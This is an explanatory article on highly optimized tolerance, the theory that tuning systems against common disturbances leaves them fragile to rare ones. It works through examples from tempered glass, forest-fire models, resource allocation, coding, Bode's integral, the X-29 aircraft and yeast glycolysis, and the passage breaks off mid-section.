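# Highly optimized tolerance: when tuning a system against common disturbances makes it fragile to others

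## What it means for a system to be robust and fragile at once

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory from physics and control engineering that when designers or natural selection tune a system to withstand common disturbances, it becomes fragile to rare, unplanned or targeted ones. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle began setting it out in 1998. Proponents have applied it to aircraft, the internet and biological evolution, and a similar question is whether training neural networks to tolerate noise makes them fragile in other ways. Other researchers trace the fragility to different causes, or doubt that tuning has to produce it.

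A perturbation is any change to a system's parts, inputs or surroundings, such as a broken component or a cold winter. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a given set of perturbations. They put "property", "system", "invariant" and "set of perturbations" in square brackets to show that anyone who uses the word must specify each one. Fragility is the opposite, meaning that a small perturbation of a specified kind causes a large loss of the specified property.

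*Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as insensitivity to perturbations rather than invariance, because hardly anything stays exactly the same when disturbed. Insensitivity comes in degrees, and a common measure in the work the paper reviews is the relative drop in performance, I = (X₀ − Xₚ)/X₀, where X₀ is performance before the perturbation and Xₚ is performance after it. In the paper's example, the question "Are bacteria robust?" has no answer until one specifies the species and its surroundings, the property (such as growth or movement), the perturbations, and how to measure the change. Some apparent contradictions in the literature arise because researchers specify these things differently. Dunne and colleagues concluded that denser food webs withstand the loss of species better. Vieira and Almeida-Neto concluded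 that denser networks withstand it worse, but they studied networks of species that benefit each other, not food webs.

Several familiar virtues of systems are forms of robustness, each to a different disturbance. Alderson and Doyle treat reliability as robustness to component failure and efficiency as robustness to scarce resources. A system can easily have one without the other.

### A pane of tempered glass

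Many car side windows are tempered glass. Manufacturers make it by heating an ordinary sheet to about 620 degrees Celsius and then blasting its surface with air for a few seconds. The outside cools much faster than the centre. When the centre cools later, it pulls inward on the outer layers, which leaves the surface in compression and the core in tension. Glass usually breaks because tension opens one of the microscopic flaws on its surface, and the compression holds these flaws shut. According to Ford, in *How is tempered glass made?*, ordinary, slowly cooled (annealed) glass breaks at 6,000 pounds per square inch and tempered glass at about 24,000.

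This strength comes with tension in the core, which can make the glass shatter once something pierces the compressed surface. Dawara and Viswanathan (2026), in *Dynamic fragmentation of residually stressed solids*, fired a pointed steel dart 2.4 millimetres thick at plates with the same kind of internal stress. Once the dart had pierced the compressed layer, the plates broke into a dense mesh of fragments. Control experiments on untempered glass confirmed that the stored stress was responsible, much more than the blow itself. Kooij, van Dalen and colleagues (2021), in *Explosive fragmentation of Prince Rupert's drops leads to well-defined fragment sizes*, made a single notch in the edge of a tempered plate 24 centimetres square, and the fracture ran through the whole plate at about 1,500 metres per second. Dropping ordinary plates from one or two metres did not break them into enough pieces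 to measure, so they had to throw the plates hard onto thick glass. Glaziers cut ordinary glass by scoring a line and snapping the sheet along it, but a tempered sheet tends to shatter when cut this way.

If the property is staying in one piece, a tempered pane is robust to bending and pressure but fragile to a crack that reaches the core. These statements don't contradict each other because they concern different perturbations. The choice of property matters just as much. If the property is not injuring people nearby, shattering isn't a failure, because tempered glass breaks into small, fairly harmless crumbs rather than the jagged shards that annealed glass produces. This is one reason cars use tempered glass.

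### Random, worst-case and unplanned perturbations

Discussions of robustness often conflate three contrasts. One is between random perturbations, which happen by chance, and directed ones, which a person or procedure chooses for their effect. In network studies, researchers delete nodes (the points that links connect) either at random or in order of importance, for example starting with the node that has the most links. Schwarze and colleagues conclude from the comparisons they review that many kinds of targeted deletion do more harm than random deletion. They also find that this difference is much larger than the differences among targeting methods.

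The average case and the worst case are two ways to summarize the effects of the same set of perturbations. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and losing any one of nine reduces its output by 1%, while losing the tenth reduces it by 91%. The average loss is 10% and the worst is 91%. A directed perturbation may not be the worst one. A network of 100 nodes contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten, far too many to try, and as Schwarze and colleagues point out, no known ranking of nodes reliably picks out the most damaging set. The damage from a directed attack is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

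A perturbation is planned for if designers or selection tuned the system against perturbations of that kind. Alderson and Doyle write that biological and technological systems can withstand large changes in their parts and environment and still be extremely fragile to novel perturbations, meaning those they were not tuned against. A novel perturbation need not be an attack. Glass sometimes contains tiny stones of nickel sulfide, which can expand some time after manufacture and, in a tempered pane, start a crack from inside. The pane then bursts with nobody near it, because compressing the surface doesn't guard against cracks that start this way. Directed attacks can also be planned for, as when a locksmith designs a lock to resist burglars. A perturbation that was once unplanned for can later be planned for. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Fast and the Slow*, a guide to glass breakage for engineers,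 advises those who order fully tempered glass to have it heat-soaked, which makes later spontaneous breakage less likely.

### Gaps and trade-offs

A system has a gap if it withstands random perturbations better than directed ones of the same size. Showing a gap requires one system, two classes of perturbation and a common scale for their size, such as the number of nodes deleted. A trade-off is a stronger claim. It means that tuning made the system more tolerant of one class of perturbations and less tolerant of another, compared with a system not tuned in that way. HOT is a theory of trade-offs. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) summarizes it as the view that evolution makes organisms more robust to common conditions and in exchange leaves them with rarer, potentially devastating sensitivities.

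Evidence of a gap is much easier to find. In 2019 the American motoring association AAA tested six small hand tools for escaping from a car, and AAA's *Vehicle Escape Tools are a Lifesaver* (2019) reports that four of them shattered tempered side windows, even though tempered glass is four times as strong as ordinary glass. But the test included no annealed windows, so it doesn't show whether tempering made the glass more or less vulnerable to such tools. None of the six tools got through laminated windows, but that result doesn't show the effect of tempering either, because laminated glass is constructed differently.

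Tuning a system against one class of perturbations can raise its tolerance of another class (a shared gain), leave it unchanged (no effect) or lower it (a trade-off). Heat treatment of glass shows all three, if we take its purpose to be strength under load. STRUCTURE magazine describes annealed glass as susceptible to breakage from uneven heating by the sun and heat-treated glass as typically resistant, which is a shared gain. The effect on breakage from nickel sulfide inclusions depends on how far the treatment goes. Fully tempered glass is at least four times as strong as annealed glass, but it can burst from these inclusions and annealed glass does not, so this is a trade-off. Heat-strengthened glass, which manufacturers cool more slowly than fully tempered glass, is about twice as strong as annealed glass and does not burst from the inclusions either, so the milder treatment has no effect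 on this tolerance.

We cannot tell the three results apart by the size of the gap. In the invented figures below, all four systems perform equally well when undisturbed.

| System | Loss under random perturbation | Loss under directed perturbation of the same size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Tuned, shared gain | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| Tuned, no effect on the directed class | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
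| Tuned, trade-off | 5% | 80% | 75 points |

Every system in the table, including the untuned one, has a gap between its losses under random and directed perturbations. The gap is wider in all the tuned systems, even where tuning reduced both kinds of loss. Someone who examined only the tuned systems would see high tolerance of random perturbations alongside heavy losses under directed ones and might well blame the tuning, which would be wrong in two cases out of three. Determining whether tuning made a system more fragile requires comparing its directed losses with those of the untuned system, which are 60% (first row).

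The comparison also has to be between systems of equal performance. Suppose an attack cuts a tuned network's traffic from 100 units to 60, and the same attack cuts an untuned network's traffic from 50 units to 40. The tuned network has lost more, both in units and as a share. Yet it still carries more than the untuned network did before the attack, and its heavier loss may come from operating at a higher level rather than from the tuning. Comparing it with an untuned network that also carried 100 units would separate the two explanations. Such a comparison is easy with window glass, because annealed and tempered sheets of the same thickness work equally well when undisturbed, but a comparable untuned system is often hard to find for organisms and large engineered systems.

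### Power laws

*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) recounts Carlson and Doyle's argument that systems built to work optimally in an uncertain environment can produce losses whose sizes follow a power law. In a power law, the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size. Suppose 1,000 fires each burn at least one hectare, and the number that reach a given size falls in inverse proportion to that size. Then 100 of them reach 10 hectares, 10 reach 100 hectares and one reaches 1,000. Under an exponential distribution with the same first drop, from 1,000 fires to 100, the expected number reaching 100 hectares is only one hundred-millionth. The few large fires also account for much of the land burned, since the nine between 100 and 1,000 hectares together burn about as much as the 900 between one and ten. The exponent here is 1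 if one counts the fires above each size and 2 if one uses the density of fires at each size, so an exponent can mislead if the measure isn't given. Marković and Gros also warn that other heavy-tailed distributions look much like a power law over a limited range, and that telling them apart takes data spanning several orders of magnitude. Kooij and colleagues found that the fragments of ordinary glass plates follow a power law, from pieces nearly as large as the plate down to specks, while tempered plates break into pieces of a typical size.

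### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a text, into an output. Training sets the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. (In HOT models, loss means the damage that an event does.) The developer chooses how to calculate the loss. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which is about 0.1 for 90% and 2.3 for 10%. Gradient training calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. Repeating these steps over many batches of examples brings the loss down.

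Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It moves the weights in directions that reduce the loss on those examples, whereas independent random noise moves them in no preferred direction. The size of either change is the distance between the old weights and the new, so we can test a single network for a gap between its tolerance to noise and its tolerance to fine-tuning of the same size. Testing for a trade-off, in which training a network to tolerate noise makes it more fragile to fine-tuning, also requires a second, equally accurate network that was not trained to tolerate noise.

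## The case that optimization itself creates fragility

Carlson and Doyle compare tuned and untuned systems in a toy model of a forest, where it is easy to build both and set the same fires in each. They conclude that optimization itself produces the fragility. They later published a simpler model that reduces the argument to dividing a fixed budget among several hazards.

### A forest on a grid

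Carlson and Doyle's short 1998 paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest as a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each holding either one tree or nothing. A single spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below and beside it, then to their neighbours, until the whole connected patch has burned. If it hits an empty site, nothing burns. A planner chooses where to plant trees, knowing the probability of the spark landing on each site, for example from records of earlier fires, but not where it will land. The planner wants to maximize the yield, the average density of trees left after one spark, which equals the density planted minus the average share of the grid that burns.

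A small example shows why leaving some land empty can raise the yield. Suppose a spark is equally likely to land on each of eleven sites in a row. If the planner fills the row with trees, any spark burns everything and the yield is zero. One gap in the middle leaves two patches of five trees and a yield of about 0.50. Two gaps leave three patches of three trees, and the yield rises to 0.60. With five gaps, every tree stands alone and a fire never burns more than one, but so much land is empty that the yield falls back to 0.50.

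Now suppose the planner ignores the sparks and plants each site of a very large grid at random, with the same probability everywhere. At low densities the patches are small and little burns. At a density of about 0.59, called the percolation threshold, a connected patch first stretches from one edge of the grid to the other. This patch is so full of holes at the threshold that it covers almost none of the grid, but its share grows quickly as the density rises. The yield is then the density minus the square of that share, because the share is both the chance that the spark hits the patch and the amount that burns if it does. At a density of 0.8, nearly all the trees belong to the spanning patch, so the yield is only about 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. Random planting therefore does best at the threshold, with a yield of about 0.59, and planting more trees beyond that lowers the expected yield.

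In the tuned version, the planner starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always at the site where it most raises the expected yield. This leaves firebreaks, even though the planner doesn't design them explicitly. Suppose a single empty site separates two patches of 50 trees, and each patch has a 1% chance of being hit. The average loss from the two patches is one tree. Planting the empty site would join them into a patch of 101 trees with at least a 2% chance of being hit, and the average loss would be just over two trees. Planting would add one tree but raise the average loss by slightly more than one, so the planner leaves the site empty. If each patch had only a 0.1% chance of being hit, joining them would raise the average loss by about a tenth of a tree, and it would be better to plant.

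This procedure examines very few of the possible layouts. Even if the planner continued until the grid was full, it would compare only about 525,000 placements, whereas the number of layouts has 309 digits. Yet Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9 with it. Such a yield requires a density above 0.9, far past the percolation threshold, but the yield does not collapse at the threshold because the gaps in the forest are no longer random. The trees form compact cells enclosed by lines of empty sites, and the cells are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare.

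In Carlson and Doyle's main example, sparks are most common in one corner of the grid and become rarer along the tail of a Gaussian, or bell curve. Their probability falls by a factor of hundreds of thousands across the grid in one direction and more than 200 trillion in the other. Carlson and Doyle chose this steep decline to show that fires can follow a power law even when the sparks do not. The planner lets patches grow where sparks are rare, so the rarest fires are also the largest. Power laws also appeared with exponential sparks and with sparks from a Cauchy distribution, which is itself heavy-tailed. They appeared again when the planner could only clear straight lines across the whole grid, a restriction that allows the best arrangement to be found exactly. The average fire in the tuned forests was much smaller than in a random forest near the threshold, even though the tuned forests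 had more trees.

### Missing firebreaks and misplaced sparks

The tuned forest depends on every piece of its firebreaks. If a tree grows in one of the empty sites, fire can spread through it into the next cell. In the row of eleven sites, filling one of the two gaps adds a tree but lowers the yield from 0.60 to 0.43, which is worse than the yield with a single well-placed gap. In a random forest, small changes in the layout don't change the distribution of fire sizes.

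The tuned forest also depends on sparks falling where the planner expected. Carlson and Doyle report that if a layout optimized for a Gaussian distribution of sparks receives them evenly across the grid, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, because a patch of 100 trees is then ten times as likely to be hit as a patch of ten. If the forest has about the same number of patches of each size, large fires become the most common. In a random forest, the distribution of fire sizes doesn't depend on where the sparks fall, because no part of the forest differs systematically from any other.

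Of these two changes, the misplaced tree is better evidence of fragility because it alters only one of 1,024 sites. Replacing the Gaussian distribution of sparks with a uniform distribution is a huge change, since it makes a spark in the safest corner many trillions of times as likely. A planner who got the probabilities only slightly wrong would suffer much smaller losses.

Despite these results, the tuned forest can outperform a random one even when sparks fall evenly across the grid. Suppose its largest patch covers half the grid and all the others are small. Sparks would then hit the large patch half the time and burn about a quarter of the grid on average. Starting from a density above 0.9, the yield would still be around 0.65, compared with 0.59 for random planting at its best. A random forest with a density of 0.9 yields only about 0.09, so a missing firebreak or a shift in the sparks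 can hardly make it worse. Comparing forests of equal yield would be fairer, but no random forest has a yield close to 0.9. In this model, the sensitivity comes with performance that an untuned system cannot reach.

The same is true of water flowing through pipes, one of Carlson and Doyle's physical examples. Whether the flow is smooth or turbulent depends on the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the water and the width of the pipe. In straight, smooth pipes the flow can stay smooth up to a value of 100,000, while in rough, twisting ones it becomes turbulent below 1,000. For the same drop in pressure, the smooth pipe carries far more water, but it is extremely sensitive to vibrations, slight wall roughness and small amounts of dissolved polymer. A little extra roughness matters less in a rough pipe, where the flow is already turbulent.

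### The four features of HOT

Carlson and Doyle list four features that distinguish tuned systems of this kind:

1. They perform well and are robust to the uncertainties they were designed for.
2. They are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations.
3. Their internal arrangement is specialized and structured, and would almost never arise at random.
4. The sizes of their losses follow a power law.

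Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of the four features of highly optimized tolerance (HOT). A random forest at the percolation threshold also produces power-law fires, and in the rival theory of self-organized criticality, systems reach such a threshold without any design. A power law therefore cannot show that a system was optimized. Carlson and Doyle suggest a different test: rearrange the system slightly, change its surroundings, or replace specialized parts with more random ones. If its behaviour changes radically, it is probably a HOT system. This test can reveal that a system depends on special structure, but processes other than optimization might have produced that structure.

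*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) reports that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states in the forest model. Carlson and Doyle's longer *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999) extends the comparison to models of sand piles, where adding design also completely changes the models' characteristics. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour more generally as "inevitably intertwined", rather than as accidents of evolution or by-products of particular engineering methods. Simplified forest models show that optimization can produce fragility, but they cannot establish such a general claim. Determining when optimization must produce fragility requires examining what drives the result.

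### Dividing a fixed budget among hazards

In the original forest model, the fragility disappears on a large enough grid. Manning, Carlson and Doyle describe this as a pathology of the model in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. A firebreak needs to be only one site wide, so a line across a 32 by 32 grid takes up 1/32 of the land, while a line across a grid with a million sites on each side takes up a millionth. On the larger grid, the planner could clear a line every thousand sites in both directions, which would use about 0.2% of the land and limit any fire to a millionth of the forest. The yield would be about 0.998 wherever the sparks fell, so the planner would not need to know their distribution, and a hole in a firebreak would only double the size of a tiny fire.

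Fragility in the forest therefore requires protection to be scarce as well as optimized. Real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain, as Manning and colleagues point out, and later HOT models either limit the total amount of protection or charge for it. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, set a limit and remove the geography altogether. In their probability-loss-resource model, a planner faces a list of hazards. Hazard i occurs with probability pᵢ, receives an amount rᵢ of some protective resource, and causes a loss xᵢ when it occurs. More protection means a smaller loss:

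xᵢ = rᵢ^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly protection reduces losses. If β is 1, doubling the resource halves the loss, and if β is 2, doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter. Doyle and Carlson's own formula also subtracts a constant so that full protection brings the loss to zero, but the constant doesn't affect how the planner should divide the resource.

The planner wants to minimize the expected loss, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ, while the resources r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ add up to a fixed total R. At the best division, moving a sliver of resource from one hazard to another can bring no further gain, so an extra sliver must be worth the same everywhere. Its value for hazard i is the rate at which the expected loss pᵢrᵢ^(−β) falls as rᵢ grows. Setting that rate equal to the same number λ for every hazard gives

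βpᵢrᵢ^(−(1+β)) = λ, and so rᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

Common hazards receive more protection, though less than in proportion to their probability. Since xᵢ = rᵢ^(−β), the loss xᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(−β/(1+β)), and solving this for the probability gives

pᵢ is proportional to xᵢ^(−(1+1/β)).

This is a power law linking the size of each loss to its probability, and it holds for any list of probabilities.

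For forest fires, β equals the number of spatial dimensions. Doubling the number of evenly spaced firebreaks in each direction uses about twice as much land and leaves patches a quarter of the size, so β is 2. For a one-dimensional row of trees, β is 1.

### An example with three hazards

Suppose β is 1, the planner has one unit of resource, and the three hazards have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. An even split gives each hazard a third of a unit and a loss of 3, so the expected loss is also 3. Moving a hundredth of a unit from the rare hazard to the common one would reduce the expected loss from the common hazard by about 0.08 and increase that from the rare hazard by only about 0.001. The planner should therefore keep moving resources towards the common hazard until the reduction and the increase are equal, which happens when each share is proportional to the square root of the probability.

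| Hazard | Probability | Loss, even split | Resource, tuned | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 3 | 0.703 | 1.42 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 3 | 0.222 | 4.50 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.074 | 13.49 |

Tuning lowers the expected loss from 3 to 1.82. The losses follow the predicted power law, with an exponent of 2 when β is 1. For instance, the rare hazard does three times as much damage as the uncommon one and is one-ninth as likely.

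If the probabilities are reversed, so that the least protected hazard occurs 90% of the time, the tuned division has an expected loss of 12.6, while the even split still has 3. Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong assumptions about the probabilities can misallocate resources in this way, "sometimes with disastrous effects". But a complete reversal is an extreme mistake. If only the rare hazard becomes more likely, at the expense of the common one, the tuned division remains better than the even split until the rare hazard's probability rises from 1% to about 11%. At 10%, the tuned division's expected loss is 2.9.

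Even if the planner has every probability right, the rare hazard still occurs 1% of the time and causes a loss of 13.49, compared with 3 under the even split. An adversary who could choose the hazard would choose this one and do 4.5 times as much harm as under the even split. Both designs use the same budget, so the optimized one trades protection against the rare hazard for protection against common ones.

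The trade-off is unavoidable in this model because the total is fixed. Giving one hazard more than an equal share leaves at least one other with less, and the loss from that hazard is then larger than under the even split. This is true of any uneven division, even a careless one. Optimization concentrates the shortfall on the hazards that the planner believes to be rarest, where it adds least to the average loss. If all the hazards are equally likely, the even split is already optimal and tuning creates no fragility.

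The neglected losses can become very large. Manning and colleagues calculate where to place firebreaks along a line on which sparks become exponentially rarer with distance, using a slightly modified cost function that makes the equations easier to solve. If length is measured in units over which the density of sparks falls by a factor of about 2.7, the patch after one of length l should have length e^l − 1. Starting from a patch of 0.5, the next five have lengths of about 0.65, 0.91, 1.49, 3.45 and 30.4. The last is about 60 times as long as the first and receives about one spark in 1,100.

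Their analysis gives another reason not to rely on the power law. On this line, the number of fires above a given size falls with an exponent of 2 among small fires and 1 among large ones. If the model instead treats fire size as varying smoothly from place to place, the exponent is 2 throughout. All of these systems are optimized, but the exponent depends on how densely the planner can place firebreaks and how the model represents space.

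### What the calculation assumes

The argument requires the total resource to stay fixed. If better performance gives a system more resources for protection, the system could eventually become safer against every hazard than it was before tuning. In the three-hazard example, doubling the budget and dividing it in the same proportions would halve every loss, though the rare hazard would still do 4.5 times as much damage as under an even split of the larger budget. With 4.5 times the original budget, the tuned division would reduce the rare hazard's loss to 3, the same as under the original even split.

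The model also assumes that each unit of resource protects against only one hazard. If a single unit could protect against all three at once, every loss would be 1 and there would be no tradeoff. Many real measures protect against more than one hazard. A fire engine can drive to whichever part of the forest is burning, and heat treatment makes glass more resistant both to loads and to uneven heating. Because the model excludes such shared gains by assumption, it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Doyle and Carlson say that their strongest assumptions are that the hazards are independent and that protection doesn't change their probabilities. A road through a forest may violate the second assumption, because it works as a firebreak but also brings in people who start fires.

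Hazards missing from the planner's list need a separate argument. Doyle and Carlson write that HOT systems can be extremely fragile to perturbations they were not designed to handle, such as new viruses or invasive species that existing resources don't work against. But an even split among the three known hazards doesn't protect against a fourth either. To show that tuning makes a system more vulnerable to an unplanned hazard, one has to show that the untuned system had some tolerance of it, perhaps by accident, and that tuning removed that tolerance. Slack that the planner cuts as wasteful could provide such tolerance, but the calculation includes no slack.

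Data compression satisfies the model's assumptions exactly. A compression program replaces each symbol in a message with a code word made of zeros and ones, and the message is shortest if common symbols have short code words. The receiver must be able to tell where each code word ends, so no code word may be the beginning of another. If one code word is simply 0, all the others have to start with 1, so it uses up half of the available space. A code word of length L uses up a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. This fixed budget is a mathematical limit that more spending cannot raise. Once all the space is in use, shortening one code word means lengthening another.

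Suppose four symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code words are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 digits, compared with 2 if every symbol gets two digits. If the probabilities are then reversed to 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, this code averages 2.625 digits, while the two-digit code still averages 2. The penalty is milder than in the three-hazard example because the length of a code word grows only with the logarithm of the symbol's rarity. Doyle and Carlson treat this kind of coding as the special case in which β is zero, the only one in which their model produces no power law. The trade-off remains, which supports their view that the power law is the least important feature.

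Both models also assume that the planner knows the probabilities and optimizes only the average. A planner can instead give up some yield to guard against design flaws or several sparks at once, and *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* considers planners who are averse to large losses. How much fragility remains then depends on how much yield the planner must give up to reduce it.

Another criticism is that the model assumes a single planner. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) objects that it is hard to imagine one designer optimizing a whole complex system, since many separate parties usually control small parts of it. The paper replaces the planner with self-interested players who make their own decisions. Doyle and Carlson concede that nobody deliberately optimized the websites and forests they model. Planting one tree at a time partly answers the objection because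 it needs no master plan, and Carlson and Doyle liken it to natural selection. But each tree still goes where it most benefits the whole forest. A landowner who cared only about their own plot would have little reason to leave a gap that mainly protected the neighbours. The owner would still have to divide a limited budget among the hazards on that plot, and the three-hazard calculation would apply there.

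## The case that fragility can be moved but not removed

The trade-off among hazards in Doyle and Carlson's model depends on a fixed budget, which the model assumes. In control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct their own errors, a theorem proves that the budget is fixed for some systems. A controller for such a system can reduce some disturbances only by amplifying others, whether or not anyone has optimized it.

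### Feedback and sensitivity

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and acts to reduce any error. A car's cruise control, for example, opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. The correction is slightly delayed, which hardly matters on a long hill. But on a road that rises and falls quickly, the extra power may arrive when the car is already going downhill, making its speed vary more than it would with a fixed throttle.

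Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of oscillations at different frequencies, and the sensitivity function S gives the effect of feedback at each frequency. If |S| is 0.1, feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size, and if |S| is 2, it doubles them. The formula is S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the correction the loop produces for each unit of remaining error. If L is 9 and the correction is in step with the error, S is 0.1. A correction that arrives half a cycle late counts as negative, so an L of −0.5 gives an S of 2, and an L of −0.9 gives 10. At −1, the oscillation keeps itself going and the system is on the edge of instability. A high peak in |S| therefore also shows that the system is close to instability. Where |S| is 10, L is only 0.1 away from −1, so a small error in the engineer's model could hide an instability.

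### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s, found that the logarithm of |S|, added up over all frequencies, is zero for a stable system. Later researchers extended the result to systems that are unstable without control:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second (6.3 rad/s is one cycle per second). The numbers p are the system's unstable poles, the rates at which deviations grow if nothing corrects them. With a pole at 6 rad/s, a small deviation grows as e^(6t) and doubles every 0.12 seconds. If a pole is a complex number, only its real part is used.

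The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so in a stable system the two areas must cancel. Suppose a controller cuts all disturbances below 1 rad/s to a tenth of their size. Since ln(0.1) is −2.3, amplification at other frequencies must add an area of 2.3. Spreading that area evenly from 1 to 11 rad/s makes disturbances in that range 26% larger, while spreading it evenly from 1 to 2 rad/s makes disturbances there ten times as large.

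The control engineer Gunter Stein calls this quantity "dirt". In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003, he compares the designer to a ditch digger, who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any (Stein, 2003). Nearly all the amplification has to fit below a frequency he calls the available bandwidth. Stein explains that spreading it over an infinite range of high frequencies, in a layer too thin to matter, would require L to follow a precise curve over a very wide range, and real machines don't behave that predictably above the available bandwidth.

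The controller can still be well worth using. If slow disturbances typically have size 10 and fast ones 0.1, the controller that spreads its amplification up to 11 rad/s reduces the slow ones to 1 and raises the fast ones only to about 0.13. It becomes a liability if large disturbances start arriving at the higher frequencies. This is a true trade-off because the same system without feedback, where |S| is 1 at every frequency, would handle the slow disturbances worse and the fast ones better.

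The theorem applies to a stable loop that has one input and one output and follows rules that don't change over time. The loop must also be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response. The controller can use only present and past measurements. At high frequencies, L must fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

Chen's lecture notes, *Principles of feedback design*, show that there may be no trade-off if L falls more slowly. For example, a loop whose correction builds up at a rate k times the error has |S| = ω/√(ω² + k²), which is below 1 at every frequency. But if k is 1 and the loop also contains a motor that takes about a second to respond, |S| rises to 1.47 near 1.2 rad/s. Most machines contain lags of this kind. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much feedback speeds up the system.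 In the loop without the motor, feedback speeds up the response, so the integral is negative. In the loop with the motor, the rates at which deviations die away add up to the same total with and without feedback, so the integral is zero.

### An unstable aircraft

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rose slightly, the extra lift pushed it up further. Its designers accepted this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. They made the X-29 only modestly unstable at supersonic speeds, where they wanted the benefit. But the centre of lift moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the X-29's unstable pole reached 6 rad/s at subsonic speeds.

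Stein puts the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s. If feedback has no effect above that frequency, the whole area of 6π must come from frequencies below it. The average of ln|S| between 0 and 40 rad/s is then 6π/40, or about 0.47, so with any controller |S| must reach at least e^0.47, or about 1.6, somewhere in that range.

A controller that only just met this limit would keep the aircraft stable but do nothing else useful, since it would amplify every disturbance below 40 rad/s by 60%. Stein also requires good performance up to 3 rad/s. In his idealized design, |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, then stays flat up to 40. This adds 3 to the area that the flat part must supply, so the peak is e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.73, close to Stein's 1.75. The controller reduces disturbances below about 1.7 rad/s and amplifies all those from there up to 40 rad/s.

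Stein calculates that a realistic version of this design would become unstable if its corrections lagged by a further 35 degrees, about a tenth of a cycle. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees. Several design teams tried to meet the rules with sophisticated optimization software before agreeing it was impossible, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption.

The same calculation explains why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broomstick. If all the mass of an upright stick is at the top, its unstable pole is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity. That gives about 3 rad/s for a one-metre stick and 8 rad/s for a 15-centimetre one. Stein estimates that people can control movements up to 10 or 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, the middle of that range, the smallest possible peak is about 2.2 for the long stick and 7.6 for the short one.

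In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), NASA's Jared Grauer compared the X-29 calculation with detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the integral numerically and agreed that 40 rad/s was a suitable figure for the bandwidth. Stein had attributed this limit to bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers, but Grauer found that the bending began only at about 70 rad/s and that the limit came from the control program and the motors that move the control surfaces. In one model with a pole at 3.05 rad/s, a change to the program raised the effective bandwidth from about 16 to 40 rad/s, which lowers the smallest possible peak from 1.8 to 1.3.

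The integral is exact, but the fragility it implies depends on a bandwidth that designers can partly change. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing an aircraft. For NASA's X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft, estimates based on the hardware alone gave lower peaks than the detailed models did, but direct checks still showed adequate margins.

### Why yeast cells can oscillate

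Cells break down glucose in a series of reactions called glycolysis, which produces ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity. The first steps consume two molecules of ATP and the later ones produce four. Glycolysis is hard to control because it needs its own product to start. If a cell speeds up the first steps because ATP is low, it lowers ATP further at first.

In yeast, the concentrations of molecules in this pathway sometimes rise and fall rhythmically, and biologists have long wondered whether the rhythm has a purpose. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that it is a side effect of tight control. They model the pathway with two quantities, the level of ATP and the level of the intermediate molecules. ATP inhibits the enzyme that starts the process, and the strength of this feedback is h. If demand for ATP rises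 by a small fraction δ, the level of ATP eventually changes by δ/(h − a), where a measures how strongly the first reaction depends on ATP. Strong feedback therefore keeps ATP steadier, but the model is stable only if

0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q))/q

Here q is the ATP spent at the start for each unit of net gain, k is the rate of the later reactions, and g is the strength of a second feedback, through which ATP also inhibits a later enzyme.

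When q and a are 1, k is 3, g is 0 and h is 2, a 3% rise in demand lowers ATP by 3%. Raising h to 3 halves the drop to 1.5%, but ATP fluctuates more before it settles. Raising h to 4 would cut the drop to 1%, but the model then reaches its stability limit and starts to oscillate. In a cell with this pathway, a smaller lasting error therefore comes with larger fluctuations after a change.

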